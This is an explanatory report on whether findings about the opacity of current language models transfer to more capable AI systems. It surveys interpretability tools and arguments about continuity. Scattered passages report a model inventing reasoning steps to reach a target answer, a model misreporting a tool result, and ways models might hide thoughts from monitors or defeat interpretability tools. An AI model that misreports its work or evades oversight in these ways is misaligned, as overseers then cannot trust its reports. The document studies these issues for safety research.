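# Whether findings about the opacity of current language models carry over to more capable AI systems

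## What opacity means and what it is for a finding to transfer

Large language models are computer programs that write text by predicting it one small piece at a time. Their developers can specify every arithmetic operation a model performs but can seldom explain why it gave one answer rather than another. Interpretability is the field that tries to provide such explanations. It has produced many results about how well people can understand a model's workings, all of them from models that existed at the time of the experiment. Whether these results will remain true and useful for later, more capable systems depends a good deal on what exactly the experimenters found.

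### How a language model works

Today's language models are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes how they produce text. The program cuts its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each with an identifying number. A common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". The program then turns each number into a vector, a long list of values learned in training. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step moves information between positions in the text, so an earlier "baseball" can remove the animal meaning from the vector for "bat". A second step, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, processes each position separately using many simple units called neurons. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position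 into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. The numbers the model computes in this process are called its activations.

The rules inside those layers come from training rather than from a programmer. In pretraining, an automatic procedure adjusts billions of parameters, called weights, until the model predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text. Reinforcement learning (RL) usually follows. The model makes attempts at a task, a person or a program scores them, and training strengthens the behaviour that scored highly. Developers use RL to make models helpful and to make them reason at length before they answer. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, borrows his colleague Chris Olah's description of such systems as "grown more than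 they are built". He contrasts them with ordinary software, where a video game character speaks a line because a programmer put it there.

### Two windows

Researchers can look for explanations in the activations or in the text that a model writes while it reasons.

Anyone who holds a model's weights can record its activations, but working out what they mean is hard. On the usual account, a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons, and a single neuron helps represent several unrelated concepts. Researchers try to separate these concepts with white-box methods, which read activations or weights. The simplest is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to detect one concept they have chosen in advance, such as whether a statement is true. With a sparse autoencoder, researchers don't have to choose the concepts in advance. It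 rewrites the activations as a sum of a few "features" from a large learned dictionary, and researchers then label each feature by looking at the passages where it is active. Circuit tracing maps how features influence one another as the model produces an output.

The other window into a model is its chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning text it writes before it answers or acts. Anyone can read this text without tools, but it may not match the model's computation. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced a case in which it did not. The model already had a target answer, worked backwards from it, and made up the value of an intermediate step so that the written reasoning would reach that answer. The researchers could tell because they were also examining the model's internal computation.

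### Opacity depends on who is looking, and with what

*The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) discusses simulations whose steps are too fast and too many for any human to check. Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to an agent at a given time if the agent does not then know every epistemically relevant element of the process. The process is *essentially* opaque to that agent if the agent's nature makes it impossible to know every such element.

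Opacity is a relation between a process, an observer and a moment, so it can change while the process stays the same. In Humphreys's example, some equations can only be solved by brute computation. If mathematicians found exact solutions, that step would no longer be opaque, though the equations would be the same. Something similar happened to language models in July 2026, when Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The paper introduces the Jacobian lens, which turns an activation into a short list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to produce, now or later, on average over a thousand sample prompts. The lens gives sensible words in many of the earlier layers, where an older technique, the logit lens, gives gibberish, though roughly the first third of the network remains noisy. The paper applies the lens to Claude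 Sonnet 4.5, which predates it, so the model became less opaque without changing.

Under Humphreys's definition, ignorance of a single relevant element makes a process opaque, so every language model is opaque and the definition cannot be used to compare two models. Here, opacity instead means the degree to which people with given tools cannot tell how or why a model produces its behaviour. How much they need to know depends on the question. A person who wants to find out whether a model is lying need not follow each multiplication, and doing so would not help much. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg's similar point that a complete record of every molecule in a glass of water would be a mountain of computer tape in which nobody could find the turbulence or the temperature.

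### What a finding consists of

An opacity finding is a result about how readable some models are. It consists of the models the researchers examined, the tool they used, the task they set, and what they concluded. Summaries often give only the conclusion, so "this probe caught these lies in this model" becomes "probes can detect lying". The finding transfers if it also holds for another set of models, which in this report means more capable ones.

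Findings differ in what they assert, and the differences affect how they age.

A *positive reading* is a result of the form "this tool detects X". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 4.6 contains several. The company's researchers identified sparse autoencoder features related to a model's awareness that it is being tested, and tracked them during training. In roughly one in a thousand reinforcement-learning transcripts, one class of these features was active for reasons that held up on inspection. A positive reading has to be checked again on each new model, because the new model may encode the same concept differently.

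A *limit* is a result of the form "most of the computation remains unexplained". Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features in a medium-sized model, and guesses that even a small one may contain a billion concepts or more. A limit depends on the tool as much as on the model. Better tools can overturn it, so a limit found in 2024 may already be out of date, even for the same model.

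An *inability* is a result of the form "the model cannot hide Y". When Anthropic's researchers told a model not to think about something, the Jacobian lens sometimes showed the thought anyway, followed by the word "damn". A low score for CoT controllability, the share of cases in which a model obeys an instruction about the form or content of its reasoning text, is also an inability. Of the three, an inability is the most directly connected to capability, because it is something the model is bad at, and models improve. The positive readings also rely on it, because a detector is much less useful against a model that can alter what the detector picks up.

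### An example: a quarter of the prompts

Anthropic's circuit-tracing work of March 2025 shows how many things a single number can depend on. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method, which Lindsey and colleagues applied to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from October 2024.

The researchers first train a second network to imitate the model's MLP layers using features, only a few of which are active at once. For Haiku the largest version had 30 million. Then they take one prompt and build a replacement for the model on that prompt alone. Features stand in for the neurons, the attention patterns are copies of the original's, and "error nodes" supply whatever the features fail to reproduce. With the attention patterns frozen, features affect one another linearly, and each link gets a definite strength:

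$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of the source feature and $w_{s \to t}$ is the weight of its connection to the target. The links make up an attribution graph. Even a short prompt can produce millions of links, so an algorithm prunes the graph, typically removing nine nodes in ten, which loses about a fifth of the explained behaviour. Analysts then group related features by hand. Because the graph describes the replacement model, they finally test it on the original model by suppressing or injecting features and checking whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

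In one example, the researchers prompted the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph runs from "Dallas" features to "Texas" features and then to "Austin". When the researchers swapped the Texas features for California ones, the model answered "Sacramento", which is good evidence that it identifies the state as an intermediate step. The graph also contains a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model uses both the two-step route and a shortcut.

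Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gives "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts we've tried", though they add that the share is hard to quantify precisely. This does not mean that a quarter of the model is understood, because even in the successful cases, they say, the mechanisms they describe are a small fraction of those at work. The researchers also chose the prompts and judged for themselves whether the insight was satisfying.

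The failures have identifiable causes. The method takes attention patterns as given, so it cannot explain them. Haiku correctly picked 1945 from three possible years for the end of the Second World War, and the graph showed that the model had marked that option as correct, but not how it had identified the right answer. The model also refused a malware request written in scrambled spelling. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the analysts could not trace the source of the refusal.

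### What it would take for the quarter to hold later

To test whether the figure also holds for a model two years newer, researchers would need a new replacement network, because the old features are specific to Haiku, and they would have to decide how large to make it. Keeping it at 30 million features would show how well a tool of the old size works on the new model, while letting the number grow would show whether toolmakers have kept pace. Both tests are reasonable, and they could easily give opposite answers.

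Choosing the prompts is harder. Anthropic noted in its summary of the work that understanding a circuit took a few hours of human effort on prompts of only tens of words, whereas the reasoning of modern models runs to thousands. A fair repetition would use short prompts like the one about Dallas, but it would miss most of what people now use these models for.

Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and other groups have since replicated and extended the method, and Neuronpedia hosts their results. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that raw MLP neurons give as sparse a description as sparse autoencoders do, which casts some doubt on how much unmixing the earlier tools had to do. *ADAG* (Arora and colleagues, 2026) automated the description of the graphs from end to end. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*,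 Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) used a language model for the grouping step, and their system recovered the intermediate step in 97 of 100 prompts about capitals. Automating this step saves a lot of labour, but the method already did well on questions of this type, such as the Dallas one, so the result does not show that its overall success rate has risen above a quarter.

There is some evidence from a much more capable model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic computed attribution graphs for it, using a different kind of replacement network, on transcripts that had caught its researchers' interest. In one, a software tool returned 492 for a sum whose correct answer was 491, and the model reported that the tool had returned 491. The graph showed the model drawing on an answer it had worked out itself while reading the question. So the claim that circuit tracing *can* expose hidden intermediate steps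 has carried over to this model. How often it does so can't be estimated from hand-picked transcripts.

Anthropic also tested transfer directly, though only between very similar models. Its researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on one snapshot of Opus 4.6 and checked it on other snapshots from the same training process. The reconstruction error and sparsity stayed stable, which is reassuring about how well the autoencoder's dictionary fits the other snapshots, but less so about whether the feature labels are still accurate.

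### Two ways for transfer to fail

A finding most obviously fails to transfer when the property it describes no longer holds in the new model. For example, a probe may lose its accuracy, the model may learn to suppress a thought that its predecessor could not, or a measured rate may fall from a quarter to a twentieth.

The property can also still hold but no longer be relevant to the risk. Circuit tracing might succeed as often as before on one-line questions, while the plans that worry people unfold over thousands of tokens. Written reasoning might stay fully legible while the step that matters moves into the activations. Recurrent depth (running the same layers several times before producing a token) makes this possibility more serious.

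The case of the misreported sum shows a little of this. Features related to deception were active, which made the researchers suspect an intent to deceive, but the graph suggested a more innocent cause. Another tool, a model trained to describe activations in plain language, then indicated that the original model represented its wrong report as deceptive after making it. The researchers were right that deception features were active, but this did not settle whether the model had meant to mislead anyone. Lindsey and colleagues are similarly careful about negative results. They write that if their method found no problem in a model, that should lower suspicion only modestly, because there is a good chance that the method missed the relevant computation.

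Researchers can check whether a property still holds in a new model by rerunning the old experiment. If the property still holds but is no longer relevant, the experiment will give the same result as before, so researchers also have to work out again where in the new model a dangerous computation would take place and whether the tool can examine it.

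## The case that today's models are a good guide

Researchers cannot experiment on models that do not exist yet, so to say anything about future systems they have to assume that those systems will resemble present ones in some respect. According to the continuity view, the resemblance is close and most findings about opacity, both discouraging and encouraging, will carry over. Four arguments support this view. They come from people who were mostly working on other questions, such as how to plan safety research or whether image and language models learn the same things, so each argument needs an extra step before it applies to readability.

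### The same process will make future systems

Gradient descent, the automatic procedure that trains a network, repeatedly changes each weight slightly in whichever direction reduces the error. Nothing in the procedure favours a result that people can follow. If this is why current models are opaque, and developers keep training models this way, future models will be opaque for the same reason, and the same kinds of tool should work on them.

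Gradient descent also produces regularities, which may make large networks easier to understand. Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, notes that features often come in families, such as a set of detectors for the same shape at different angles. A large database is understandable because it has structure, and he hopes the same is true of large networks. Some features also recur across networks, such as the filters for edges at a particular angle that image models reliably develop. If this recurrence, which he calls universality, is widespread, then "effort invested in understanding one model can transfer to others". If it is rare, interpretability is like biology in a world where every species has cells with completely different parts. He expects universality to hold to some extent, but allows for a middle case where researchers must relearn some lessons from scratch. Most of his examples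 are from image models, because the mixing of concepts across neurons has made such structure harder to find in language models.

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) give the fullest defence of the premise about the future in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a plan from Google DeepMind. They assume that the way developers now build frontier systems "will continue to represent the dominant approach" to increasing capability for the foreseeable future, and call this the current paradigm continuation assumption. They argue that the current approach can keep going, since the computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year and could plausibly reach 10,000 times that of GPT-4 by 2030. Other approaches, they add, will struggle to displace it, because it has the expertise and capital behind it and no mature alternative shows similar promise. If a new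 paradigm does take over, they write, "we will need to fundamentally reconsider our approach".

However, Shah and colleagues define the paradigm very broadly, as scaling up computation and data, using learning and search to turn them into capabilities, and finding algorithms that do this more efficiently. This definition covers today's chatbots as well as the 2016 program that mastered Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. It would also cover both a model that reasoned in text and one that reasoned entirely in its activations. Shah and colleagues allow that radically different training techniques could arise within the paradigm. So the paradigm could continue while the part of the model that researchers know how to read became less important. The first argument is strong only for successors with roughly the same architecture and training recipe.

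### Capable models may learn the same things

The second argument does not depend on the recipe staying the same. Different networks learn about the same world, so they may end up representing it in similar ways. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks with different objectives, data and even kinds of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

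To measure convergence between an image model and a language model, they take 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each picture, they find the ten others that the image model places nearest to it. For its caption, they find the ten captions that the language model places nearest. The score for item $i$ is the share of neighbours that the two lists have in common:

$$s_i = \frac{|\mathcal{N}_k^{a}(i) \cap \mathcal{N}_k^{b}(i)|}{k}$$

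Here $\mathcal{N}_k^{a}(i)$ is the set of the $k$ nearest neighbours of item $i$ in model $a$, and $k$ is 10. The average over all items is 1 if the models agree completely and about 0.01 if they are unrelated. Huh and colleagues found that the better a language model was at predicting text, the more it agreed with image models. Among 78 image models, those that could do more tasks were also more alike.

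"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three reasons why models' representations might converge as the models become more capable. Fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a few, so general models have less room to differ. Larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, if there is one. Networks also favour simple solutions, and may do so more strongly as they grow. All three pressures should increase with capability, which would support applying findings about today's models to more capable ones.

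Huh and colleagues also derive convergence mathematically for an idealised world of discrete events. They consider a network that learns to tell pairs of observations that occurred close together from pairs that did not. Its best strategy is to make the inner product of two vectors equal, up to a constant, to

$$K_{\mathrm{PMI}}(x_a, x_b) = \log \frac{P(x_a \mid x_b)}{P(x_a)}$$

which is large when seeing $x_b$ makes it much more likely that $x_a$ is nearby. If pictures and text both record every event without loss, these probabilities are the same for both, so both networks arrive at the same similarities. Real captions leave out most of what is in a picture, and no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". In practice the highest score was only 0.16, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether the rest of the gap is noise or real disagreement. They also say that their argument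 covers only systems that do many tasks well. A specialised system might rely on shortcuts that have little to do with reality.

### What the critics found

Part of the apparent convergence between models came from how it was measured. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that some similarity scores rise with model size even when the two models have nothing in common. Wider layers raise the score that unrelated data get by chance. Deeper models have more pairs of layers to compare, and researchers usually report the highest-scoring pair. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing of pictures and captions many times and counted only similarity above what the shuffled data produced. With this correction, the correlation between language ability and centered kernel alignment, which compares the whole pattern of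 similarities among the items, fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For the nearest-neighbour measure, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They interpret this to mean that models increasingly match in which items they place near each other, but not in how far apart they place them. They say this refines the original hypothesis and does not refute it.

Whether models' representations converge globally is still an open question. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) reports that with the original preprocessing, corrected CKA, a global similarity measure, still rises with language-model size at some layers. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that global and local measures compare different things, so a difference between their results is hard to interpret.

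*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) challenges the neighbour result. With only 1,024 pictures, two models may agree on a picture's neighbours because the set contains nothing closer. When the set was enlarged to 15 million, agreement between an image model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. For a picture of a car, the image model's nearest neighbour might now be another car in the same pose, while the language model's might be a caption about the same make. *From Plato to Aristotle* attributes the fall at least partly to scale, since the nearest ten neighbours out of millions lie much closer than the nearest ten out of a thousand. That is right, but pairs of models of the same kind still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the same stricter test. The test therefore does reveal a real difference between image and language models.

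Koepke and colleagues also found that recent language models no longer follow the old trend on tests of reasoning and knowledge. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, replied that the trend persists if the captions are informative. With detailed human-written captions, agreement with an image model correlated at 0.66 with scores on a general-knowledge test, and still at 0.59 after they cut the captions to a tenth of their length. But agreement did not correlate significantly with scores on mathematical word problems, which makes the hypothesis harder to extend to reasoning.

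The dispute about image models matters less for opacity than it first seems, because interpretability researchers mostly want to carry findings from one language model to the next. The critics' own results support continuity between language models. Koepke and colleagues compared how six language models from different families ordered descriptions of images within a category, and found correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. Herbst and colleagues found neighbour scores of around 0.5 between two language models, against a little over 0.3 for the best pairs of separately trained image and language models.

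Even so, a high similarity score does not mean that a tool built for one model will work unchanged on another. These measures ignore rotation, so two models can score high even if they arrange the same items along different axes. A probe is a direction in one model's space, so researchers would have to retrain it, or fit a map between the two spaces, before using it on the other model. A high score also doesn't establish what an activation represents. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) discusses an old philosophical puzzle called the disjunction problem. If an internal state occurs in response to dogs and sometimes to foxes, it might represent "dog" and sometimes be wrong, or it might represent "dog or fox" and always be right. Similarly, a feature that looks like deception in two models could represent deception in both, or something that tends to accompany it.

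### Natural abstractions

The natural abstraction hypothesis, which the alignment researcher John Wentworth sets out in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, is a more ambitious explanation of why minds might share concepts. Its premise is that most details of a physical system have no effect on anything far away, so a short summary can capture the ones that do. A gas has an astronomical number of molecules, for example, but its temperature and pressure are enough for most purposes. Wentworth proposes that human concepts are summaries of this sort, and that "a wide variety of cognitive architectures" will learn approximately the same ones. If he is right, researchers could expect to find recognisable concepts even in a system with an unfamiliar design.

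A commenter on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* objected that a concept can be useful without being the only useful one. Another gave the example of traditional Polynesian navigators, who track an imagined reference island against the stars. The navigators have great difficulty with Western maps, and Western anthropologists with the navigators' methods, even though their brains are nearly identical and they deal with the same sea. Concepts like justice may also depend on human instincts and history in a way that "tree" does not.

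Wentworth replied that minds need not all use the same abstractions. A tribe near the equator, for example, may have no concept of snow. He claims that natural abstractions are approximately discrete, with no second concept of snow arbitrarily close to the first, so two minds that both have the concept can be confident they mean the same thing. If he is right, the concepts a future system shares with people would be much easier to interpret, though the system might still do its important thinking with other concepts. The mathematical support is also incomplete, as Wentworth largely accepted when critics pointed this out, and he regards the hypothesis as an empirical claim that still needs testing.

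### Shared concepts, different reasoning

Even if models share concepts, they might use them differently. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared 16 language models from eight families on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. They divided each model's layers at the first point where a probe could predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. The average similarity between models, measured by CKA, was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. They conclude that models take in a question in similar ways but work out their answers differently.

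Usama and Chang report that untrained networks with random weights scored higher (0.864) than trained ones (0.612), which is a serious problem for their measurements. Much of the similarity in early layers may come from the architecture rather than training. The drop in similarity in later layers is harder to dismiss, because a transformer's width is usually the same at every layer, so width alone cannot explain it. But late layers also prepare the next token, and these models have different vocabularies, so some of the divergence may be unrelated to reasoning.

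In another test, closer to what a safety researcher would want to do, they trained a probe on one model to predict whether that model would answer correctly, then applied the probe to another model. The probe was right 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Deleting the relevant information from the activations changed at most 5.5% of answers. The models shared some information about correctness, but it was barely enough for a useful detector and had little effect on their answers.

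In mathematics, models were more alike on questions that most of them got right, but on the other three kinds of problem they were more alike on questions that most got wrong. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic allows few correct methods, so successful models have to resemble one another. A defender of continuity can best reply with a similar argument, that more capable systems will do harder tasks and harder tasks leave fewer ways to succeed.

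But similar networks can learn different methods for the same arithmetic task. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) examined small networks trained on modular addition, in which ten o'clock plus five hours makes three o'clock. Earlier work had found a method that resembles turning the hand of a clock. Structurally similar networks often learned a different method, which the paper calls the Pizza algorithm, and some ran several imperfect copies of it in parallel. Varying the networks' width and attention strength produced abrupt switches between the two methods. These are toy networks trained on one task, so the results do not contradict the idea that having to perform many tasks narrows the options. They show that a circuit researchers have worked out in one network may be absent from a similar network that does the same job.

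### Progress without large jumps

The third argument is that each generation of models is close enough to the last for researchers to notice when something changes. Shah and colleagues call this approximate continuity. They assume that general capabilities "will scale fairly smoothly and predictably with the availability of computation", research effort and data. They don't assume that progress will be smooth over calendar time. If AI speeds up research, progress could become very fast and still be smooth relative to these inputs.

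The assumption that AI capabilities grow without large jumps allows for some surprises, provided they are not too large, frequent or general. A model should not go in one step from being unable to do a task to doing it reliably, and a sudden gain should stay within a narrow area, where a lack of other skills will limit the harm. Historically, large jumps are rare in technologies that many people are working to improve, because progress is the sum of many separate advances that seldom arrive together. In AI, one study used small training runs to predict a larger model's average error on 17 tasks to within one percentage point. Another study, which extrapolated across a tenfold increase in computation, was off by up to 20 points, so it offers weaker support. Shah and colleagues found only a few cases of a model jumping from chance to above 90% on a task in a single step of scaling.

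Even if capability grows smoothly, readability may change suddenly. The case for smoothness depends on averaging over many tasks, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge that performance on individual tasks is often unpredictable even when the average is not. Most opacity findings concern narrow questions, such as whether a probe catches a certain kind of lie or whether a model can control what it writes in its chain of thought. A sudden gain in the ability to hide from monitors would satisfy all three of their conditions, yet it could immediately make the main evidence about the model unreliable. Something similar happened on a small scale in the modular-addition networks, whose method changed abruptly while they went on adding.

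Shah and colleagues use the assumption to justify testing their methods repeatedly as capabilities improve, so that flawed assumptions come to light while the stakes are still manageable. Defenders can therefore reply that it was never meant to guarantee that old results would last. Repeated testing is a good reason to expect warning of a failure, if researchers do rerun the tests and the tests can detect that kind of failure. But the assumption gives little support to relying on a result from several model generations ago, because many small changes can add up to a large one.

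### Findings that outlasted the models

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, argued in 2022 that empirical findings often generalise surprisingly far, even across the sudden appearance of new abilities, though he also holds that such abilities make current trends a poor guide to the future. His evidence includes adversarial examples, which are inputs with a small, deliberate change that makes a network misclassify them. Researchers discovered these in 2013. By 2022 the field had adopted large-scale pretraining, and models could pick up tasks from a few examples, but as far as he knew every neural network remained vulnerable. The main partial remedy was still to train networks on such inputs.

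His second example is data efficiency. From about 2016, papers showed that pretrained networks needed fewer examples to learn a new task, and that more and better pretraining data reduced the number further. Someone extrapolating that trend would have expected models that learn from a handful of examples, and such models were later built. His third example is a prediction. He expects a network that is proficient at a task to generalise to unfamiliar situations in one of a fairly small number of sensible ways, and he expects this to remain true as networks become more powerful.

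Steinhardt also draws examples from biology, because modern deep learning is young. In the mid-twentieth century, researchers known as the phage group studied viruses that infect bacteria, though many biologists doubted that anything so simple could teach them much. Their work led to the discovery of restriction enzymes, the basis of genetic engineering. Jacques Monod later worked out how genes regulate one another by studying a gut bacterium, and the essentials hold in humans. One objection is that all life shares a common ancestry, unlike neural networks. Steinhardt answers that findings generalise because of some underlying mechanism, which is often obvious only in hindsight. The phage group also already knew a lot about humans and could look for what they had in common with microbes, an advantage that interpretability researchers lack. Without such knowledge, an observer who had seen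 only bacteria might expect intelligent life to reproduce by splitting in two.

None of Steinhardt's machine-learning examples is about reading a model's internals, and he chose the two historical ones knowing how they had turned out. They still suggest which kinds of findings last. The vulnerability to adversarial inputs persisted, and so did the direction of the trend in data efficiency, but the number of examples a model needed changed enormously. By analogy, the finding that networks represent many concepts in a form that a simple probe can detect might hold for a long time, while the finding that a method gives insight on a quarter of prompts is unlikely to. Steinhardt makes one large exception for a deceptive AI much smarter than people. Such an AI might change its internal features to defeat interpretability tools, and he agrees that measurements of it would then be unreliable. He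 hopes to use evidence from earlier models to avoid building such a system.

### What the view predicts

These arguments support a continuity view. If it is right, then when developers scale up a model without changing much else, tools that researchers retrain with similar effort should work about as well as before, and readability should change gradually with model size. Successive language models should keep resembling each other by corrected measures, so fitting a map from one to the next should get no harder. The weaknesses that monitors rely on, such as a model's poor control over its own reasoning text, should disappear gradually over several releases. Without better tools, most of the computation in a more capable model should remain unexplained, as it does in current models.

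It would count against the view that today's models are a good guide if a method worked on every size of a model family and then failed abruptly on the next, if an inability disappeared between two releases with similar overall capability, or if models became less alike internally as they improved. Such results should count even if they come from models with new architectures or heavier reinforcement learning, because DeepMind's definition of the current paradigm includes such changes. A view that holds only while developers change nothing would also be of little use for predicting the systems they will build.

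## The case that future systems will be opaque in new ways

Someone could accept every result in the continuity case and still doubt that the continuity will last much longer. Supporters of the discontinuity view argue that more capable systems will differ from today's in ways that directly affect how well people can understand them, so findings from current models will stop applying, perhaps all at once. They give three separate reasons but often don't distinguish them.

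The *architecture claim* is that developers will adopt designs in which reasoning takes place where current tools cannot trace it. The *training claim* is that models that get more of their ability from reinforcement learning will reason in whatever way earns reward, whether or not a person could follow it. The *capability claim* is that a stronger model, whatever its design or training, might have concepts that people lack, know a good deal about itself and its overseers, and have reasons to conceal what it is doing.

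### Why trends might break

Steinhardt's examples of long-lived findings support continuity, but he has also explained why trends might break. In *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different* (2022), he uses "emergence" to mean a qualitative change that results from an increase in scale. For instance, a large amount of uranium packed densely enough produces a nuclear reaction, while a little uranium does nothing special.

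He finds four such changes in the history of machine learning. The idea of statistical translation dates from 1949, but IBM published its first model only in 1988, as storage was becoming cheap enough to hold the text the model needed. Later, faster hardware made deep neural networks practical, and they overtook simpler methods that had beaten them at smaller scales. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could translate from a few examples in its prompt without having been trained to do so. Its score on a standard translation measure rose from 5 to 25 as the model grew from 100 million to 400 million parameters. The last example is "grokking", described in 2021. After 1,000 training steps, networks learning certain mathematical tasks got every training example right but almost every new example wrong. Their accuracy on new examples suddenly began to rise after about 100,000 steps and was nearly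 perfect by a million.

Steinhardt dates these changes to about 1995, 2015, 2020 and 2021. Breaks in trends are therefore becoming more frequent. Extending that pattern predicts more breaks, which contradicts the assumption behind pure extrapolation that trends will continue.

Steinhardt admits that four cases are weak evidence of a trend. He says the list probably suffers from selection and recency effects, though he offers to bet on further transitions. In an *Appendix* (2022) to the series, he calls extrapolating from so few points "pretty sketchy" and relies instead on how common emergence is in other sciences, especially biology. None of his cases is about readability, and a sudden change need not make a network harder to read. Before grokking, a network has in effect memorised its training examples. Afterwards it has something closer to a general rule, which is usually easier to explain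 than a table of memorised answers. Steinhardt gives good reason to expect surprises, but the claim that they will increase opacity needs a further argument.

### Reasoning that never becomes text

A new architecture can make specialised tools obsolete, as one of Steinhardt's examples shows. Engineers had hand-coded features for translation systems that worked phrase by phrase, and neural networks made most of that work redundant. General models that needed only a little extra training then replaced the networks built for translation. Interpretability tools are specialised too. Circuit tracing builds its replacement model around a transformer's MLP layers and attention patterns, so researchers would have to redesign the method for a system without them.

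Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives a reason to expect such designs in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of his reasons for expecting advanced AI to be lethal. He argues that words trace only the surface of human thought and that a powerful mind would not natively think in them. He uses this to argue that a system trained only to imitate human text is unlikely to become very powerful unless it develops some inner intelligence of its own.

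The same premise gives developers a motive to let models reason without text. In an ordinary transformer, any chain of steps too long for one pass through the layers has to go through written tokens. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most $\log_2 100{,}000 \approx 17$ bits, while a vector of several thousand numbers can carry far more. A model that runs its layers repeatedly, or feeds vectors back to itself, avoids this bottleneck, but that part of its reasoning leaves no text to read.

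The argument that new architectures will make systems more opaque is stronger for written reasoning than for white-box methods. A monitor that reads the chain of thought would be affected most. A probe needs only activations and a concept to look for, so a retrained probe might still work on the new design.

### Reasoning shaped by reward

A model pretrained on human text starts out writing its reasoning in readable language. But if reinforcement learning then rewards only correct answers, it doesn't directly reward grammar, explanatory steps or using words in their ordinary sense. The text could drift into a shorthand that people can't follow, even if nobody intends this and the model isn't deceptive.

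Yudkowsky describes a more direct pressure towards opacity. If developers penalise a model whenever a detector finds a bad thought, training favours models with fewer bad thoughts, but also models whose bad thoughts the detector misses. In his words, "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." Which effect is larger depends on which change training produces more easily, and he does not estimate that.

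Some researchers who favour interpretability want to use it to train models. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher, reports in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019) that Olah sees value in giving a model feedback on how it reaches its output as well as on the output itself, much as teachers ask students to show their work. Olah and his co-authors had already warned that a model trained to look good in their interface might end up "fooling us". Steinhardt has also become more interested in supervising internal representations.

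Hubinger also describes a less risky use, in which developers inspect a finished model and, if they find a problem, discard it and train another. This doesn't directly penalize readable thoughts, but a developer who kept retraining until the inspection found nothing would be selecting for models that pass it.

### A curve with a valley in it

Greater capability might make models easier to interpret, at least for a while. Olah used to illustrate this with a curve of interpretability against model strength. As Hubinger describes it, the curve starts high because the coefficients of a simple linear regression are easy to read. It then falls because somewhat stronger models lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and rely on confused substitutes. The curve rises again as still stronger models form crisper concepts. Olah found InceptionV1, an image classifier, easier to interpret than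 the weaker AlexNet. He expected the rise to continue until roughly human-level performance, when models would move on to concepts that are "still crisp but now quite alien".

On this account, interpretability would remain useful up to human-level AI, though perhaps not far beyond it. Hubinger thinks that even the final fall in interpretability only reflects the limits of a human overseer, and that an overseer with AI assistance might keep up. *AN #80*, an issue of the Alignment Newsletter, contains a similar guess that systems ten times more intelligent than people would probably still use concepts people can understand, and that people could delegate the oversight of stronger systems to these systems.

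*Is the "Valley of Confused Abstractions" real?* describes a later dispute about the dip in the middle of the curve. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda doubted that language models have one, because single-layer transformers are easier to interpret than large ones, whereas tiny image models are very hard to interpret. The post suggests in reply that the curve also starts high, so today's large language models may still be in the dip. This makes the curve fit the evidence, but only because there is no agreed scale of model strength, which lets a defender place almost any result on whichever part of the curve fits it.

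Olah then commented that he had drawn the graph for a talk in about 2017 to express a vague intuition, and that people shouldn't take it too seriously. He still saw a pattern in image models. A network that reads handwritten digits is easy to understand if it has no hidden layer and very hard if it has one, while AlexNet and InceptionV1 are progressively easier. But he listed six possible explanations, and the confused concepts of weak models were only one. Some models may overfit, learning quirks of their training data. They may pack more concepts into each neuron, which is called superposition, and overfitting may encourage this. These causes may also interact in other ways, or the pattern may be specific to vision. He suspected a mixture, but thought superposition was the main reason language models are hard to understand.

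If superposition is the main cause, the curve partly reflects the quality of the interpretability tools. Better methods for separating concepts could then fill in the valley without any change to the models, and a model's strength alone would not predict how readable it is. The far end of the curve also remains untested.

### Concepts that people do not have

DelRivo (2024) points out in *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts* that interpretability works better if a system's representations are not totally unfamiliar. A sparse autoencoder might isolate an alien concept cleanly as one feature, but a person reading the passages where the feature was active would not know what to call it.

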